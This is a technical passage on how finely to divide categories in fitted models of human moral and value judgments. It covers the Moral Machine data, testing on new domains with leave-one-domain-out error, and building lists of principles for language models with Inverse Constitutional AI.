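The six added contrasts, which Agrawal and colleagues call axes of difference, are the ones built into the game. Each applies when the two sides differ in that respect, for example when one side is human and the other animal. The final scheme has 21 contrasts, and the weight of each can depend on where the car is heading and who is crossing legally. Many of the scheme's 211 weights are redundant, because each contrast has nine weights but there are only six combinations of car position and crossing signal. About 150 weights could make the same predictions.

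An earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, included two coarser schemes. It used 12.5 million judgments, so its figures differ slightly from those in the table. Giving every character the same weight gave an accuracy of 0.571. Equal weights distinguish the two sides only when their numbers differ, which happens in at most three of the 13 dilemmas in a session. Using one weight for humans and another for animals raised accuracy to 0.630, and using twenty separate weights raised it to 0.732.

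The gains depend heavily on which categories an author adds. In the later study, two categories for circumstances added 3.7 points to a scheme that already had twenty for characters. The last 183 weights together added 0.8 points.

An automatic search also did worse than a few well-chosen categories. Agrawal and colleagues started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three characters and circumstances, and repeatedly dropped those whose weights might plausibly be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 features remained and accuracy was 0.758, lower than with the 28-feature scheme. Combinations of two or three can't express whether one side is all human and the other all animal, because that depends on all twenty characters.

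### Why sample size changes the winner

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison on samples of different sizes. The simple schemes did well with small samples and hardly improved with larger ones. The network did poorly with small samples but overtook the simple schemes with larger ones, beyond about 100,000 judgments in the earlier version of the study.

Variance and bias explain this pattern. A thousand judgments are plenty to fit the simple scheme's 22 weights but far too few to fit the network's 3,500, so the network's variance is high. With millions of judgments, its variance is small, but the simple scheme is still biased because it can't express some of the distinctions people make.

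Large samples also weaken a common defence against having too many categories. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a model by its fit plus a penalty for each weight, and lower is better. Divided by the number of judgments $n$, it is

$$\frac{\text{AIC}}{n} = 2 \times \text{average log loss} + \frac{2K}{n}$$

where $K$ is the number of weights. With 1,000 judgments, the penalty is 0.044 for the hybrid scheme and 7 for the network, so the hybrid wins easily. With 12 million fitting judgments, the network's penalty is about 0.0006. Its AIC was 0.999, compared with 1.052 for the hybrid, so its better fit outweighed the penalty almost a hundred times over. At this size, a new category passes if it lowers the average log loss by as little as 0.0000001.

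Significance tests and the one-standard-error rule have the same weakness. With about three million test judgments, the standard error of an accuracy score is roughly 0.02 points if the judgments are independent. Even if it is several times larger, the final scheme's lead of 1.2 points over the hybrid is well beyond chance. The author still has to decide whether 12 more correct predictions per thousand justify 189 more weights. They probably don't for a specification that people need to read and argue about.

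### Finding missing categories with a neural network

An author could look for missing categories by listing the dilemmas where a scheme's predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a large dataset many of the worst misses are noise, and propose a method called *scientific regret minimization*. "Regret" here means error that a better model could have avoided. The method has five steps:

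1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to predict the judgments as well as possible.
2. Fit a simple scheme to the same data.
3. List the dilemmas where the scheme's predictions differ most from the network's.
4. Read those dilemmas, work out what they have in common, and add a category for it.
5. Refit the scheme and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

To see why this can work, let $g$ be the true average judgment on a dilemma, $f$ the scheme's prediction and $h$ the network's prediction. The author wants to find dilemmas where $g-f$ is large. Comparing the scheme with the data adds the noise variance, $\sigma^2$, to the average of $(g-f)^2$. Comparing it with the network gives

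$$E[(h-f)^2] = E[(g-f)^2] + 2E[(g-f)(h-g)] + E[(h-g)^2]$$

The last two terms come from the network's own errors. If their sum is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the network's predictions estimate $g$ more accurately than the data do. Nobody can check this directly, because $g$ is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues relied on the network once it predicted better than the simple scheme.

The hybrid scheme's largest error was on a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 people chose to kill the humans. The hybrid scheme predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. Without the network's prediction for comparison, a researcher who trusted the data might mistakenly add a category for sparing animals.

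Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas. Each had the same kinds of human characters in the car's path, only pets on the other side, equal numbers on both sides, and no crossing signal. In these dilemmas, 11.3 to 25.5 percent of people chose to kill the humans, so the scheme's prediction was probably about right.

They describe the odd result as noise, but ordinary disagreement between people can't explain it. Even if the true figure were 25.5 percent, a result of 99.4 percent from 649 independent answers would be more than 40 standard errors away. A recording fault or one visitor answering hundreds of times seems more likely. The dilemma stayed at the top of the list of misses through all four rounds of changes because no sensible category could account for it.

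The comparison with the network instead supported adding categories. Some of the network's largest disagreements with the hybrid scheme were over dilemmas in which a person is crossing illegally and a pet legally. These dilemmas led to the category of humans over animals. In one of them, the scheme predicted that 70 percent of people would choose to kill the human, the network predicted 27 percent, and 30 percent chose to. The scheme's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. Similar disagreements led to the contrast between old and young.

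The method can find only categories that depend on the network's inputs. If people judged differently when tired, for example, the network could not detect it. The fourth step also relies on the researchers' judgment about what the dilemmas have in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) automates parts of the procedure, but tests it on choices between options with several attributes rather than on moral dilemmas.

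Agrawal and colleagues don't say whether they left out the test dilemmas when they looked for new categories. If they included them, the later accuracy scores are too high, though probably only by a tiny amount, because there were millions of test judgments and few rounds of changes.

### Testing the new categories on new people

Agrawal and colleagues also tested three of their discoveries in experiments with 2,086 new participants recruited online. They registered their predictions beforehand and used dilemmas made with the Moral Machine's design tool.

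In the Moral Machine studies, people protected criminals less than other humans when the alternative was to kill an animal. They seemed to excuse children who crossed illegally alone, but less so when an adult was with them. In dilemmas without a crossing signal, if the car was heading for a man rather than a woman, or for a large person rather than an athlete, people treated the person in its path almost as if they were crossing illegally. They didn't do this when the car was heading for the woman or the athlete.

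| Discovery | Differences predicted | Differences found | Cases predicted to show no difference | Cases that showed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals against animals | 18 | 18 | 0 | |
| Children crossing illegally | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| No crossing signal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both failed predictions were in the experiment on children. When the characters were girls and women and the car was heading for the young side, adding an adult made no significant difference if that side was crossing illegally (p = 0.15). When the characters were boys and men, adding an adult made a significant difference (p = 0.013) if the young side was crossing legally, although the researchers had predicted none.

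This experiment's supplementary table shows people saving the young side *more* often when an adult was present, which contradicts both the text and the original Moral Machine data. Two swapped column headings would explain this. If the headings are correct, the effect ran in the wrong direction and the experiment counts against the category.

The predictions of no difference are also weaker evidence than the others. Each percentage in the experiment on children is based on 489 judgments, so the test would often miss a true difference of 4 or 5 points.

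The result on criminals is the most convincing. The new participants saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless person, an old man or an ordinary man in the same situation. The gap was larger in the Moral Machine data, at 22 to 35 points. When the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing illegally, 37 percent of Moral Machine visitors saved the criminal rather than the dog, compared with 63 percent of the new participants. The criminal category still applied to the new participants, but a scheme that kept its weights from the Moral Machine data would have predicted the wrong majority in this case.

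This category also shows that overall accuracy barely reflects rare cases. Only about 16,000 of the 15.2 million judgments involve a single criminal against a single dog. If a scheme without the category always predicted that people would save the criminal, switching to the majority's choice in each situation would correct about 1,350 predictions and raise overall accuracy by 0.009 percentage points. That gain would not be visible in a table of accuracies, yet 326 judgments on each dilemma were enough to detect the effect. An author who suspects that a rare category matters should therefore collect cases that test it directly. Such a test would not settle whether a system should act on the category.

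### How much of the predictable part the schemes capture

The table-lookup bound of 0.804 makes it possible to estimate completeness, the share of achievable improvement that a scheme delivers. Guessing is right half the time, so the hybrid scheme's completeness is

$$\frac{0.756-0.5}{0.804-0.5} \approx 0.84$$

and the final scheme's is about 0.88. The utilitarian scheme reaches 0.72 and the deontological one 0.43.

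These figures are probably too low, because Agrawal and colleagues did not compute the bound out of sample. The lookup table predicts the most common answer to each dilemma and is scored on the same answers, which inflates its score wherever few people judged a dilemma. The dilemma in which 99.4 percent apparently killed the humans also raises its score.

The true ceiling can't be much below 0.768, since the network reached that on held-out dilemmas. If the ceiling were 0.768, the hybrid scheme would be about 96 percent complete and the final scheme 100 percent. The hybrid's 22 weights therefore capture about 84 to 96 percent of what anyone could predict from the dilemma alone. A model that also uses a person's earlier answers could exceed this ceiling, because it can predict some of the disagreement between people.

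### One narrow game

Every held-out case in these comparisons came from the same game as the fitting cases. Splitting the data by dilemma keeps exact copies in the same set, but near-copies can still end up in both. For example, Awad and colleagues calculate that the game's age dilemmas use only 461 different sets of characters. When both sides are pedestrians, each set of characters comes in six versions, depending on the car's path and the crossing signals. If researchers hold out a random fifth of the dilemmas, a test dilemma of this kind will almost certainly have another version among the fitting cases.

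The game also influenced which categories the researchers could find. The first six contrasts they added were the ones its designers had used to generate dilemmas. People respond to those contrasts, but a game built around others might have produced a different list. The Moral Machine could not have revealed a category for deception or breach of confidence, because nobody in its dilemmas lies or keeps a secret. Every outcome is also certain, so the data don't measure how people weigh a small risk of death.

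The game's format may create some of the preferences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the game's trolley-style choices. When the only visible difference between two pedestrians is that one is an athlete, a visitor has little else to base a choice on. A category for fitness could therefore predict held-out judgments from the game very well but fail when researchers ask the question differently.

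## Testing on cases from new domains

Researchers need cases from another *domain* to detect a category that works only on Moral Machine cases. A domain is a set of cases from one setting or source, such as road accidents or medical confidentiality. A fitted scheme's *transfer error* is its error on a domain that researchers did not use to build or fit it.

### Why a random split can favour a scheme that is too fine

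Suppose all the clinic's cases come from one town, where most patients work at a factory known for firing people who fall ill. When a manager asks the assistant about a patient, people rate sharing information with the manager a full point worse than sharing it with anyone else. A new category for disclosures to employers predicts held-out cases well because they involve the same factory. In a second town, employers mostly ask when someone will be back at work. People there mind these disclosures much less, and the category makes the predictions worse.

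The extra point is real in the first town, and more messages from there would only measure it more precisely. But it comes from a pattern that happens to hold in that domain, and a random split can't distinguish such a pattern from a general one.

The earlier rule for splitting a category in two can be extended to new domains. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two halves' true weights, averaged over all the domains the system might meet. In any one domain, the difference is $\delta$ plus a local deviation with variance $\omega^2$. Suppose the halves are equally common, the category's overall average is the same in every domain, and each half has $m$ ratings spread evenly over $D$ domains.

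If they don't split the category, they treat the difference as zero. In a new domain, the mean squared error in the difference is then $\delta^2 + \omega^2$. If they do split it, the new domain's own deviation still costs $\omega^2$. Their estimate also has a sampling error of $2\sigma^2/m$, and an error of $\omega^2/D$ from the luck of which domains they sampled. The $\omega^2$ appears on both sides and cancels, so splitting lowers the expected error when

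$$\delta^2 > \frac{\omega^2}{D} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}$$

With no local deviations, this is the old rule. Take $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.4$:

| Domains sampled | Cases needed in each half before splitting helps in a new domain |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No number is enough |
| 5 | More than 250 |
| 10 | More than 83 |
| 20 | More than 62 |

A random split within a single domain gives a very different result, because the squared difference there averages $\delta^2 + \omega^2$, or 0.20. The split will typically look worthwhile once each half has more than ten cases. An author with thousands of cases from one domain could make many such splits, see each one confirmed on held-out cases, and end up with a scheme that predicts worse in every other domain.

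### Three ways a new domain can differ

**A new domain may have a different mix of cases.** This hurts coarse schemes, because a broad category's weight depends on the mix of cases inside it. Suppose people rate revealing medical secrets at −2 and other secrets at −1. At a clinic where 80 percent of secrets are medical, the single category "breach of confidence" gets a weight of −1.8 and has a squared bias of 0.16. At a school where only 20 percent are medical, the same weight has a squared bias of 0.52. Separate categories for the two kinds of secret avoid this problem.

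A change in the mix can also hurt a fine-grained scheme if some of its categories have few fitting cases. If a category covers 1 percent of 1,000 fitting cases, its weight is estimated from ten ratings. With a noise variance of 1, the error in that weight adds only 0.001 to the squared error in the original domain. If the category covers 30 percent of the cases in the new domain, it adds 0.03, which is the total the K/n formula gives for a 30-category scheme.

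**People may weigh the same considerations differently in a new domain.** If they mind every breach of confidence more, coarse and fine schemes will be off by the same amount. Fine schemes lose more accuracy when the change affects the differences between narrow categories, as with the two towns' employers, because coarse schemes never fitted those differences.

**A consideration may appear that no category covers.** Suppose the assistant moves to a bank, where revealing a secret can cost a customer money, and people give that loss a weight of −2. A scheme with the single category "harm" gives the loss that category's average weight, say −1.5, and is off by 0.5. A scheme that lists only injury, deception and breach of confidence gives the loss no weight and is off by 2. Adding "other harm" whenever "harm" is split avoids this. If none of the cases used to fit the weights involve other harms,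 shrinkage sets the weight of "other harm" to the average for "harm", so the fine scheme does as well as the coarse one. Neither scheme covers a consideration that isn't a harm, such as whether the bank treats its customers equally.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

*Leave-one-domain-out testing* is cross-validation with whole domains as the parts:

1. Decide what counts as a domain, and assign every case to one, before seeing any scores.
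2. Fix the candidate schemes.
3. Set one domain aside. Fit each scheme's weights on the others, and use only those others to choose the amount of shrinkage.
4. Score every scheme on the domain that was left out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each domain has had its turn.
6. Average each scheme's scores, counting all domains equally so that the largest doesn't dominate, and choose the scheme with the lowest error.
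7. Refit that scheme on all the domains.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the same way of choosing between prediction methods. To test the categories as well as the weights, the designers of a value scheme should draw their design cases from only some of the domains, or leave one more domain unread until a final test.

In this invented example, the assistant keeps confidences in five domains, with 1,000 cases from each. The numbers are the percentages of verdicts each scheme gets wrong. "Within" means the scheme was fitted and tested on different cases from the same domain, and "new" means it was fitted on the other four domains.

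| Domain | 3 categories: within | 10: within | 30: within | 3 categories: new | 10: new | 30: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 33 | 29 | 27 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| School | 32 | 28 | 27 | 34 | 30 | 35 |
| Bank | 30 | 27 | 25 | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| Workplace | 34 | 30 | 28 | 35 | 32 | 38 |
| Family advice line | 31 | 29 | 26 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| Average | 32.0 | 28.6 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 33.6 |

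The 30-category scheme has the lowest error in every domain when fitted to cases from that domain. In new domains, the 10-category scheme has the lowest error four times out of five. A shortage of fitting cases can't explain the change, because the fits for new domains use about five times as many cases as the fits within a domain. The finest scheme's error rises by 7 points in a new domain, compared with 2.4 points for the middle scheme and 2 for the coarsest.

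### How models of risk transfer between groups of people

Andrews and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on people's attitudes to risk. Their data record the guaranteed amount of money that people consider equivalent to a lottery with two possible prizes. The 44 domains are groups of participants from 14 papers, with between 72 and 8,906 answers per group. One paper supplied 30 of the groups, each from a different country.

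They compared economic theories with flexible machine learning methods. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number here, for how strongly people dislike risk. Prospect theory has four, two for how value grows with the size of gains and losses and two for how people distort probabilities. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees and assumes nothing about how people treat risk.

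When they fitted and tested each method within a single group, the random forest beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though usually by little. To see what happened in other groups, Andrews and colleagues used three measures. Let $e_{A\to B}$ be a method's error in group B after fitting in group A. Then

$$\text{transfer error} = e_{A\to B}$$

$$\text{normalized transfer error} = \frac{e_{A\to B}}{\text{lowest } e_{B\to B} \text{ of any method}}$$

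$$\text{transfer deterioration} = \frac{e_{A\to B}}{e_{B\to B} \text{ of the same method}}$$

Normalizing the transfer error accounts for some groups being harder to predict than others. Deterioration measures how much a method would gain from data on the new group. Suppose a value scheme fitted at the clinic has an error of 1.5 at the school, a scheme of the same kind fitted at the school has an error of 1.25, and the best scheme fitted there has an error of 1.2. The normalized transfer error is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, and the deterioration is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. A scheme that predicts badly everywhere can have a deterioration close to 1, so a low deterioration doesn't mean the scheme is good.

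Fitting each method on each of the 44 groups and testing it on each of the other 43 gives 1,892 transfer errors per method, measured in dollars. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors.

| Method | Adjustable numbers | Error within a group, relative to the random forest | Transfer error | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
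| Expected utility | 1 | 1.21 | 2.56–16.41 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory without distorted probabilities | 2 | 1.22 | 2.56–16.13 | 1.04–2.35 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 4 | 1.06 | 2.46–15.99 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | Many | 1.00 | 2.71–31.39 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |

The random forest's best results are about as good as prospect theory's, but its bad results are much worse. Its transfer error was lower in about 35 percent of the pairs, though rarely by much, and in one pair it was more than 30 times as high.

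The study's closest comparison to one between nested schemes is between two versions of prospect theory, one of which has two extra parameters. The extra parameters clearly improve prediction within a group but make little difference in new groups. There, they slightly lower the top of the range for transfer error and slightly raise it for normalized transfer error, which gives more weight to mistakes in groups that are easy to predict.

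Andrews and colleagues also tried cross-validating within the fitting group to choose settings for the machine learning methods, such as tree size. The methods then predicted other groups less well than they did with the default settings. Using a random split to choose K is much the same procedure.

### Forecast intervals and exchangeable domains

The ranges in the table also work as *forecast intervals* for a group that nobody has studied. They contain 90 percent of the observed errors, but Andrews and colleagues guarantee only an 81 percent chance that the intervals will contain the error in a new group.

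The guarantee assumes that the domains are *exchangeable*, meaning that any of the 45 groups, old or new, was equally likely to be the unseen one. The new error is then a random draw from the errors for all pairs among the 45 groups. A fraction 43/45 of those pairs don't involve the unseen group, and in the worst case all the others fall outside the interval. With $n$ observed domains, $r$ of them used for each fit, and an interval that ends at the $\tau$ quantile of the observed errors, the guaranteed chance is

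$$2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1} - 1$$

With $n = 44$, $r = 1$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this is 0.81.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an AI system, because an author usually tests on domains where judgments are easy to collect, and a company may then use the system in a quite different domain. Andrews and colleagues let the new group come from a different population than the observed ones. For any limit on how different the populations could be, the worst-case upper end of prospect theory's interval stayed at or below the random forest's. So the ranking of the two methods is more robust than the width of either interval.

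### When every group faces the same lotteries

The random forest's disadvantage nearly vanished when Andrews and colleagues used only the groups from the paper covering 30 countries. Of these groups, 29 valued the same 27 lotteries, and the remaining group valued 23 of them. The intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods. The intervals for the other two measures remained somewhat separated, though less than before.

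They illustrate this with a small example. One group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, which expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit perfectly. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both methods predict $3 and miss by $1. A third group values a different lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, but the tree predicts $3 again because it was fitted to only one lottery.

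The rest of the data fit this explanation. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes. When the methods learned from one of those three, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when they learned from one of the other 41. When they learned from three groups at once, the random forest's interval narrowed considerably.

This evidence concerns money and gambles, so applying it to value categories is an inference. The closest parallel is a fine category with few or no cases to fit it on, which has the same problem as a tree facing an unfamiliar lottery. The parallel is weaker for differences in how people weigh things. The splitting rule above implies that a finer scheme will learn more of each domain's peculiarities, yet the flexible methods did no worse across the 30 countries. Prospect theory may be flexible enough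 to learn those peculiarities too, since Andrews and colleagues note that its four numbers can approximate many patterns of valuation. The theories also differ from the random forest in structure, not just in how many adjustable numbers they have, so a short list of badly chosen value categories might transfer no better than a long one.

### Moral and value judgments from several settings

Few collections of moral judgments were designed for tests across domains, but some could support them. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked when someone may jump a queue, using 12 scenarios at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. At the deli, for instance, someone who has dropped a spoon can probably get another without queuing again, but someone who wants a soda has to wait. Participants also estimated the delay to the queue, the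 benefit to the person cutting in, and what would happen if everyone were free to do the same.

These estimates could serve as coarse categories that apply to any queue. A finer scheme based on the deli cases might add a category for people who have already been served, which would have little use at airport security. An author could fit both schemes on two of the settings and test them on the third. The study randomly assigned each of the 301 analysed participants to one setting, so the three groups should be similar. If the weights differed between settings by more than chance would explain, the setting would probably be the cause.

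Moral rules could also serve as domains. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios covering four rules, such as "Do not kill" and "Do your duty". Each scenario has four versions, and each participant saw only one of them. An author could fit a scheme on three of the rules and test it on the fourth.

*Morality is Contextual* uses ten variants of each action. The paper holds out two scenarios at a time, so at least eight variants of any action remain among the cases used for fitting. Holding out all ten variants of an action would test whether the features that matter for one action also matter for another. Even that test would be limited, because the researchers chose dilemmas in which an action breaks exactly one moral rule. A scheme fitted to them might still fail in a clinic, where telling the truth can mean breaking a confidence.

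The ValueEval dataset, which labels arguments with the values behind them, includes a test on unfamiliar sources. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues built the main training and test sets from the same three sources in roughly the same proportions. They held out 279 arguments from the Islamic texts of the *Nahj al-Balagha* and 80 from *The New York Times* because these differ from the rest in style and ethical reasoning. Crowdworkers labelled the arguments from every source, so the held-out arguments differ from the main test set mostly in the cases and their wording.

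At least one program entered in the accompanying competition had a lower F1 score on the *Nahj al-Balagha* than on the main test set. Differences in how common the labels are can cause part of such a drop. If a value applies to 20 percent of arguments in one source and 10 percent in another, a program that always answers yes scores 0.33 on the first and 0.18 on the second. Transfer deterioration would be a fairer measure because it compares the program with a copy trained on the new source, but training that copy would be hard with only 80 newspaper arguments. The *Nahj al-Balagha* arguments also differ from the original text because the researchers worked out the conclusions themselves and reworded some premises to oppose the conclusion.

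### How much a few domains can show

In the invented table, the 30-category scheme's error in new domains exceeds the 10-category scheme's by 2, 5, −1, 6 and 1 points. The average gap is 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.3, so it is two standard errors above zero. With hundreds of independent results, that would be fairly good evidence. With only five, the standard error is so uncertain that a 5 percent test requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The five results also aren't independent, because any two of the fits share three domains.

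Winning in all five domains wouldn't prove that a scheme is better either. If two schemes were equally good, one or the other would still win all five one time in 16.

The formula for forecast intervals gives similarly modest guarantees. The figures below are for the widest interval it allows, from the smallest observed error to the largest, when the authors fit on one domain at a time. The true chances may be higher than these figures.

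| Domains | Guaranteed chance that a new domain's error is no larger than the largest seen | Guaranteed chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 82% | 64% |
| 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 44 | 96% | 91% |

Similar domains provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Thirty samples collected by one team with one questionnaire may share features that the next team's sample won't have. Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis, treating each of the 14 papers as a single domain. The economic theories still transferred better, but the guarantee fell from 81 to 65 percent.

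An author with a fixed budget should usually use more domains rather than more cases in each. In the earlier example, where $\omega$ is 0.4, suppose the budget covers 2,500 ratings for each half of a category. The estimated difference has a typical error of 0.18 if those ratings are spread over five domains, and 0.08 if they are spread over 25.

### When the two tests pick different schemes

The choice depends first on where people will use the system. If it will only handle messages from the first town's clinic, the within-domain test is the relevant one, and the authors can keep their category for employers. Liang points out that a model with imperfect predictions in many domains can be worth more than a very accurate model of one, because people can apply what they learn in one setting to decisions in another.

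In the invented table, the 10-category scheme scores 2 points lower than the 30-category scheme in familiar domains and 2.6 points higher in new ones. For a system used in both, 10 categories therefore produce fewer errors overall if more than about 43 percent of cases come from new domains.

Authors can also look for the reason behind the disagreement by rescoring both schemes on only the kinds of case found in both the fitting domains and the new one. If the finer scheme's disadvantage disappears, as the random forest's nearly did with shared lotteries, they probably need a wider range of fitting cases and may not need fewer categories. If the disadvantage remains, people in the new domain probably weigh things differently.

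If the schemes are nested, the authors can keep only the splits that reduce error in new domains and merge the rest.

Researchers can also use the same categories in every domain and let the weights vary. Andrews and colleagues describe a version of this in which some of a model's parameters carry over and researchers re-estimate the others in the new domain. The shrinkage formula applies here too, with the average over domains in place of the parent category. If a weight typically varies by 0.4 between domains and the noise variance is 1, the formula in effect adds about six imaginary cases at that average. With 25 local ratings for a category, researchers would keep 80 percent of the difference between the local estimate and the average. A modest survey in each new domain may therefore be enough to set the weights, provided the categories fit the cases there.

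## Specifications written as principles for a language model

An author can also write a specification as a list of sentences, such as "respect people's privacy", and leave a language model to apply them. Researchers call such a list a *constitution* and its sentences *principles*. There are usually no weights to estimate, because the model interprets the principles in each case. The number of principles takes the place of K, but its effect is different because the model fills in details that the list leaves out.

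### What the model adds to a short list

The single category "harm" gave the clinic's cases A and B the same score, so no weight could separate them. A language model given only the instruction "avoid harm" would probably judge the two cases differently, because its training text contains a lot about why an untreated infection endangers a patient's wife and a cured one doesn't. So a one-sentence principle doesn't necessarily underfit the way a single numerical category does.

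A held-out score is also harder to interpret because the model may predict many verdicts without the principles. Every test therefore needs a *no-list baseline*, in which the same model judges the same cases without them. In an invented example, a model predicts 78 percent of verdicts with ten principles and 74 percent without them. Always giving the most common verdict would be right 55 percent of the time, and the noise ceiling is 80 percent.

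| Principles | Accuracy | Completeness, starting from the most common verdict | Completeness, starting from the no-list baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 84% | 33% |
| 10 | 78% | 92% | 67% |
| 30 | 77% | 88% | 50% |

Three principles seem to capture 84 percent of what is predictable, but the model captures 76 percent with no principles. Comparing scores against this baseline also helps account for leakage. A model may have been trained on a public dataset, and memorized verdicts would raise its score both with and without the principles.

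Kundu and colleagues showed early on, in 2023, how much a model can add to the principles it is given. According to *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), they found that training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour.

How much the model adds depends on its instructions. Suppose a short list settles 60 percent of cases and is right about 75 percent of those. If the model must choose at random in the remaining cases, its overall accuracy is 65 percent. If it uses its own judgment there and is right 72 percent of the time, overall accuracy rises to about 74 percent. A list that underfits badly when the model has to guess therefore underfits much less when the model can use its own judgment.

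### Building a list from people's choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with people's choices and work back to a list of principles. Each item in their data is a pair of responses, with a label for the one that people preferred. The method has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model looks at one pair and proposes short principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this with two prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, to get a wider variety.
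2. **Cluster.** A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining principle to every training pair and answers "first response", "second response" or "not relevant".
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to predict the choices, and those relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top $n$.

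To check the list, a model reads it and predicts people's choices.

Three choices determine the granularity. The most obvious is $n$, the cap on the number of principles. The second is the number of clusters, because with too few, a good principle may disappear before anyone tests it. The third is the 10 percent rule, which removes narrow principles.

The ranking also favours broad principles. If a principle is relevant to a share $c$ of the pairs and right about a share $a$ of those, its net score per pair is $c(2a-1)$. Findeis and colleagues tested several possible biases on 7,490 choices from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. Three of them would score as follows:

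| Prefer the response that... | Relevant to | Right when relevant | Net score per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 96.9% | 57.7% | 149 |
| uses a numbered list | 17.7% | 71.6% | 76 |
| uses more formal language | 5.4% | 61.9% | 13 |

The principle about length is the least accurate of the three when it applies, but it ranks first because it applies to nearly everything. The 10 percent rule would remove the principle about formal language. With a small $n$, most of the list will probably be broad principles that are right slightly more than half the time.

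The rule offers some protection against overfitting. With 65 training pairs, a principle must be relevant to at least seven. But a useless principle that is relevant to exactly seven pairs still has a 23 percent chance of getting five or more right. If a hundred such principles reach the testing step, about 23 of them will do that well by chance.

### Agreement with and without the list

Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 response pairs, each judged by four people. They built lists from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. The no-list baseline was a "default annotator", the same model prompted to rank responses as people would. Because that model already agreed with most of the human choices, they also tested on flipped data, with every label reversed so that the correct answer was the response people had rejected. They later repeated the flipped test with 324 pairs for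 building and 324 for testing.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged over six runs. The last column shows the results of reversing every answer from the default annotator.

| Test | Default annotator | With the list | Default annotator, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choices, 65 test pairs | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
| Flipped choices, 65 test pairs | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
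| Flipped choices, 324 test pairs | 33.8% | 61.5% | about 66% |

On the flipped choices, the list raises agreement from 34 to 61 percent in the larger test. This shows that a short list can redirect a model and that the effect carries over to new pairs. But it is weak evidence that the principles captured the considerations behind people's choices, because a single instruction to do the opposite would have raised agreement more if the model had followed it perfectly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may lead the model to act against its usual preferences even on pairs the principles don't cover.

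The testing and filtering steps still contribute a lot. When Findeis and colleagues instead picked principles at random from the clusters, agreement on the smaller flipped test was only 41 percent.

On the original choices, GPT-4o did about 4 points worse with the list than without it. The researchers think the model probably concentrated on the few principles instead of using its more nuanced understanding. If so, a short list can cause a kind of underfitting by replacing better judgment the model already had. The gap could also be due to chance, since a score near 70 percent on 65 pairs has a standard error of almost 6 points. Averaging six runs may not reduce that error much. The default annotator's score varied by only about 1 point between runs, which suggests that the runs shared most of their test pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, did about 3 points better with the list.

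A further test used human choices without flipping them. Findeis and colleagues built lists of principles from 100 pairs of responses and applied them to 1,000 new pairs. They did this for two datasets, one where people had picked the more helpful response and another where people had picked the less harmful one. In both, the lists predicted people's choices better than the default annotator did. This is better evidence for the method, although part of the gain may come from identifying which of the two goals people had. A baseline with the single instruction "choose the less harmful response" would show whether the lists add anything beyond that.

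### Varying the number of principles

Findeis and colleagues describe the number of principles, $n$, as a form of regularization, since a small $n$ limits overfitting and a large $n$ allows principles that apply to few cases. They varied $n$ on 30 artificial pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average agreement was 52 percent with one principle, 75 percent with three, 87 percent with five and 90 percent with ten.

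Using more principles than there were rules helped because the method doesn't reliably find one principle for each of the three rules, and a longer list is more likely to cover them all. But the experiment measured agreement on the same 30 pairs used to build the lists, so it can't reveal overfitting, and its best value of $n$ may not suit other data.

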